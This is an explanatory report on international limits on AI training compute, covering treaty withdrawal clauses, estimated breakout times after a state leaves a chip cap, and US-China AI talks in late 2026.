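Treaties usually include terms for withdrawal but rarely set conditions for ending once they have achieved their purpose, and none of those Finke surveyed does. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defenses. Russia suspended its participation in New START before the treaty expired. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognize its withdrawal.

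Finke recommends that a limit on AI training last five years. A new organization would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members couldn't agree on conditions by then, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

The four months are based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to match the members and is starting to build. The members would need to be free to respond before it finishes. If there were no such country, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

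This reasoning favors short notice, but rivals inside the agreement need long notice. Finke's limit applies to training runs and lets countries keep their chips. If the United States gave four months' notice and then used all 14 million of its chips, it could finish a 10²⁸ FLOP training run less than five months after giving notice.

If a state withdraws from a cap on chips, its breakout time depends on what it has kept. The next table assumes that the United States withdraws with 1.6 million working chips. In cases where it gets new chips, they arrive at 50,000 H100-equivalents a day, a little below the probable growth of the American stock in 2026.

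| Preparation before leaving | Breakout time after leaving |
|---|---|
| None, and no new chips | 180 days |
| None, with new chips running after four months of construction | 158 days |
| Empty data centers ready for new chips | 80 days |
| 12.4 million old chips in storage, back in use after a month | 47 days |

A state that withdrew from the cap would gain little from building new data centers, because construction takes too long. Withdrawal would be far more dangerous if the state had kept its old chips, or had finished buildings and a supply of new chips. A cap meant to survive a withdrawal would have to require states to destroy surplus chips and limit empty data centers. This is hard to reconcile with a trial period, because a government that expects the agreement to end in five years will want to keep its chips.

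MIRI's agreement restricts withdrawal much more than Finke's. A departing state would have 12 months to help neutralize its large clusters, and the others could still act against it afterward if it raced for superintelligence. These terms would remove the danger of withdrawal if the state complied, but a government determined to leave would probably refuse to disable its chips, and the others would have to decide whether to use force. The clause may still be useful because a refusal would be an early and unmistakable warning.

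Negotiators should expect to need these provisions. The AI Futures Project estimates about a 50 percent chance that a slowdown agreement will break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is roughly 7 percent a year. At that rate, Finke's agreement would have a 29 percent chance of failing in its first five years. Degradation might give less warning than withdrawal, because a state can quietly stop cooperating with inspectors without giving notice.

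### The talks in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but their public statements have not mentioned a limit on compute. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety. Former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

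Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a name that makes it sound closer to a treaty on superintelligence than it is. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese text says "AI".

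US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China channel would let either country promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It could shorten response time a little if officials also used it to ask about suspicious activity at a data center, but it would not lengthen breakout time.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, BigGo Finance reports. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said afterward that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that chip exports remained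 in dispute.

No government appears to have endorsed a cap on civilian compute. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's opposition matters because the United States would have to give up the most chips under most versions of a cap.
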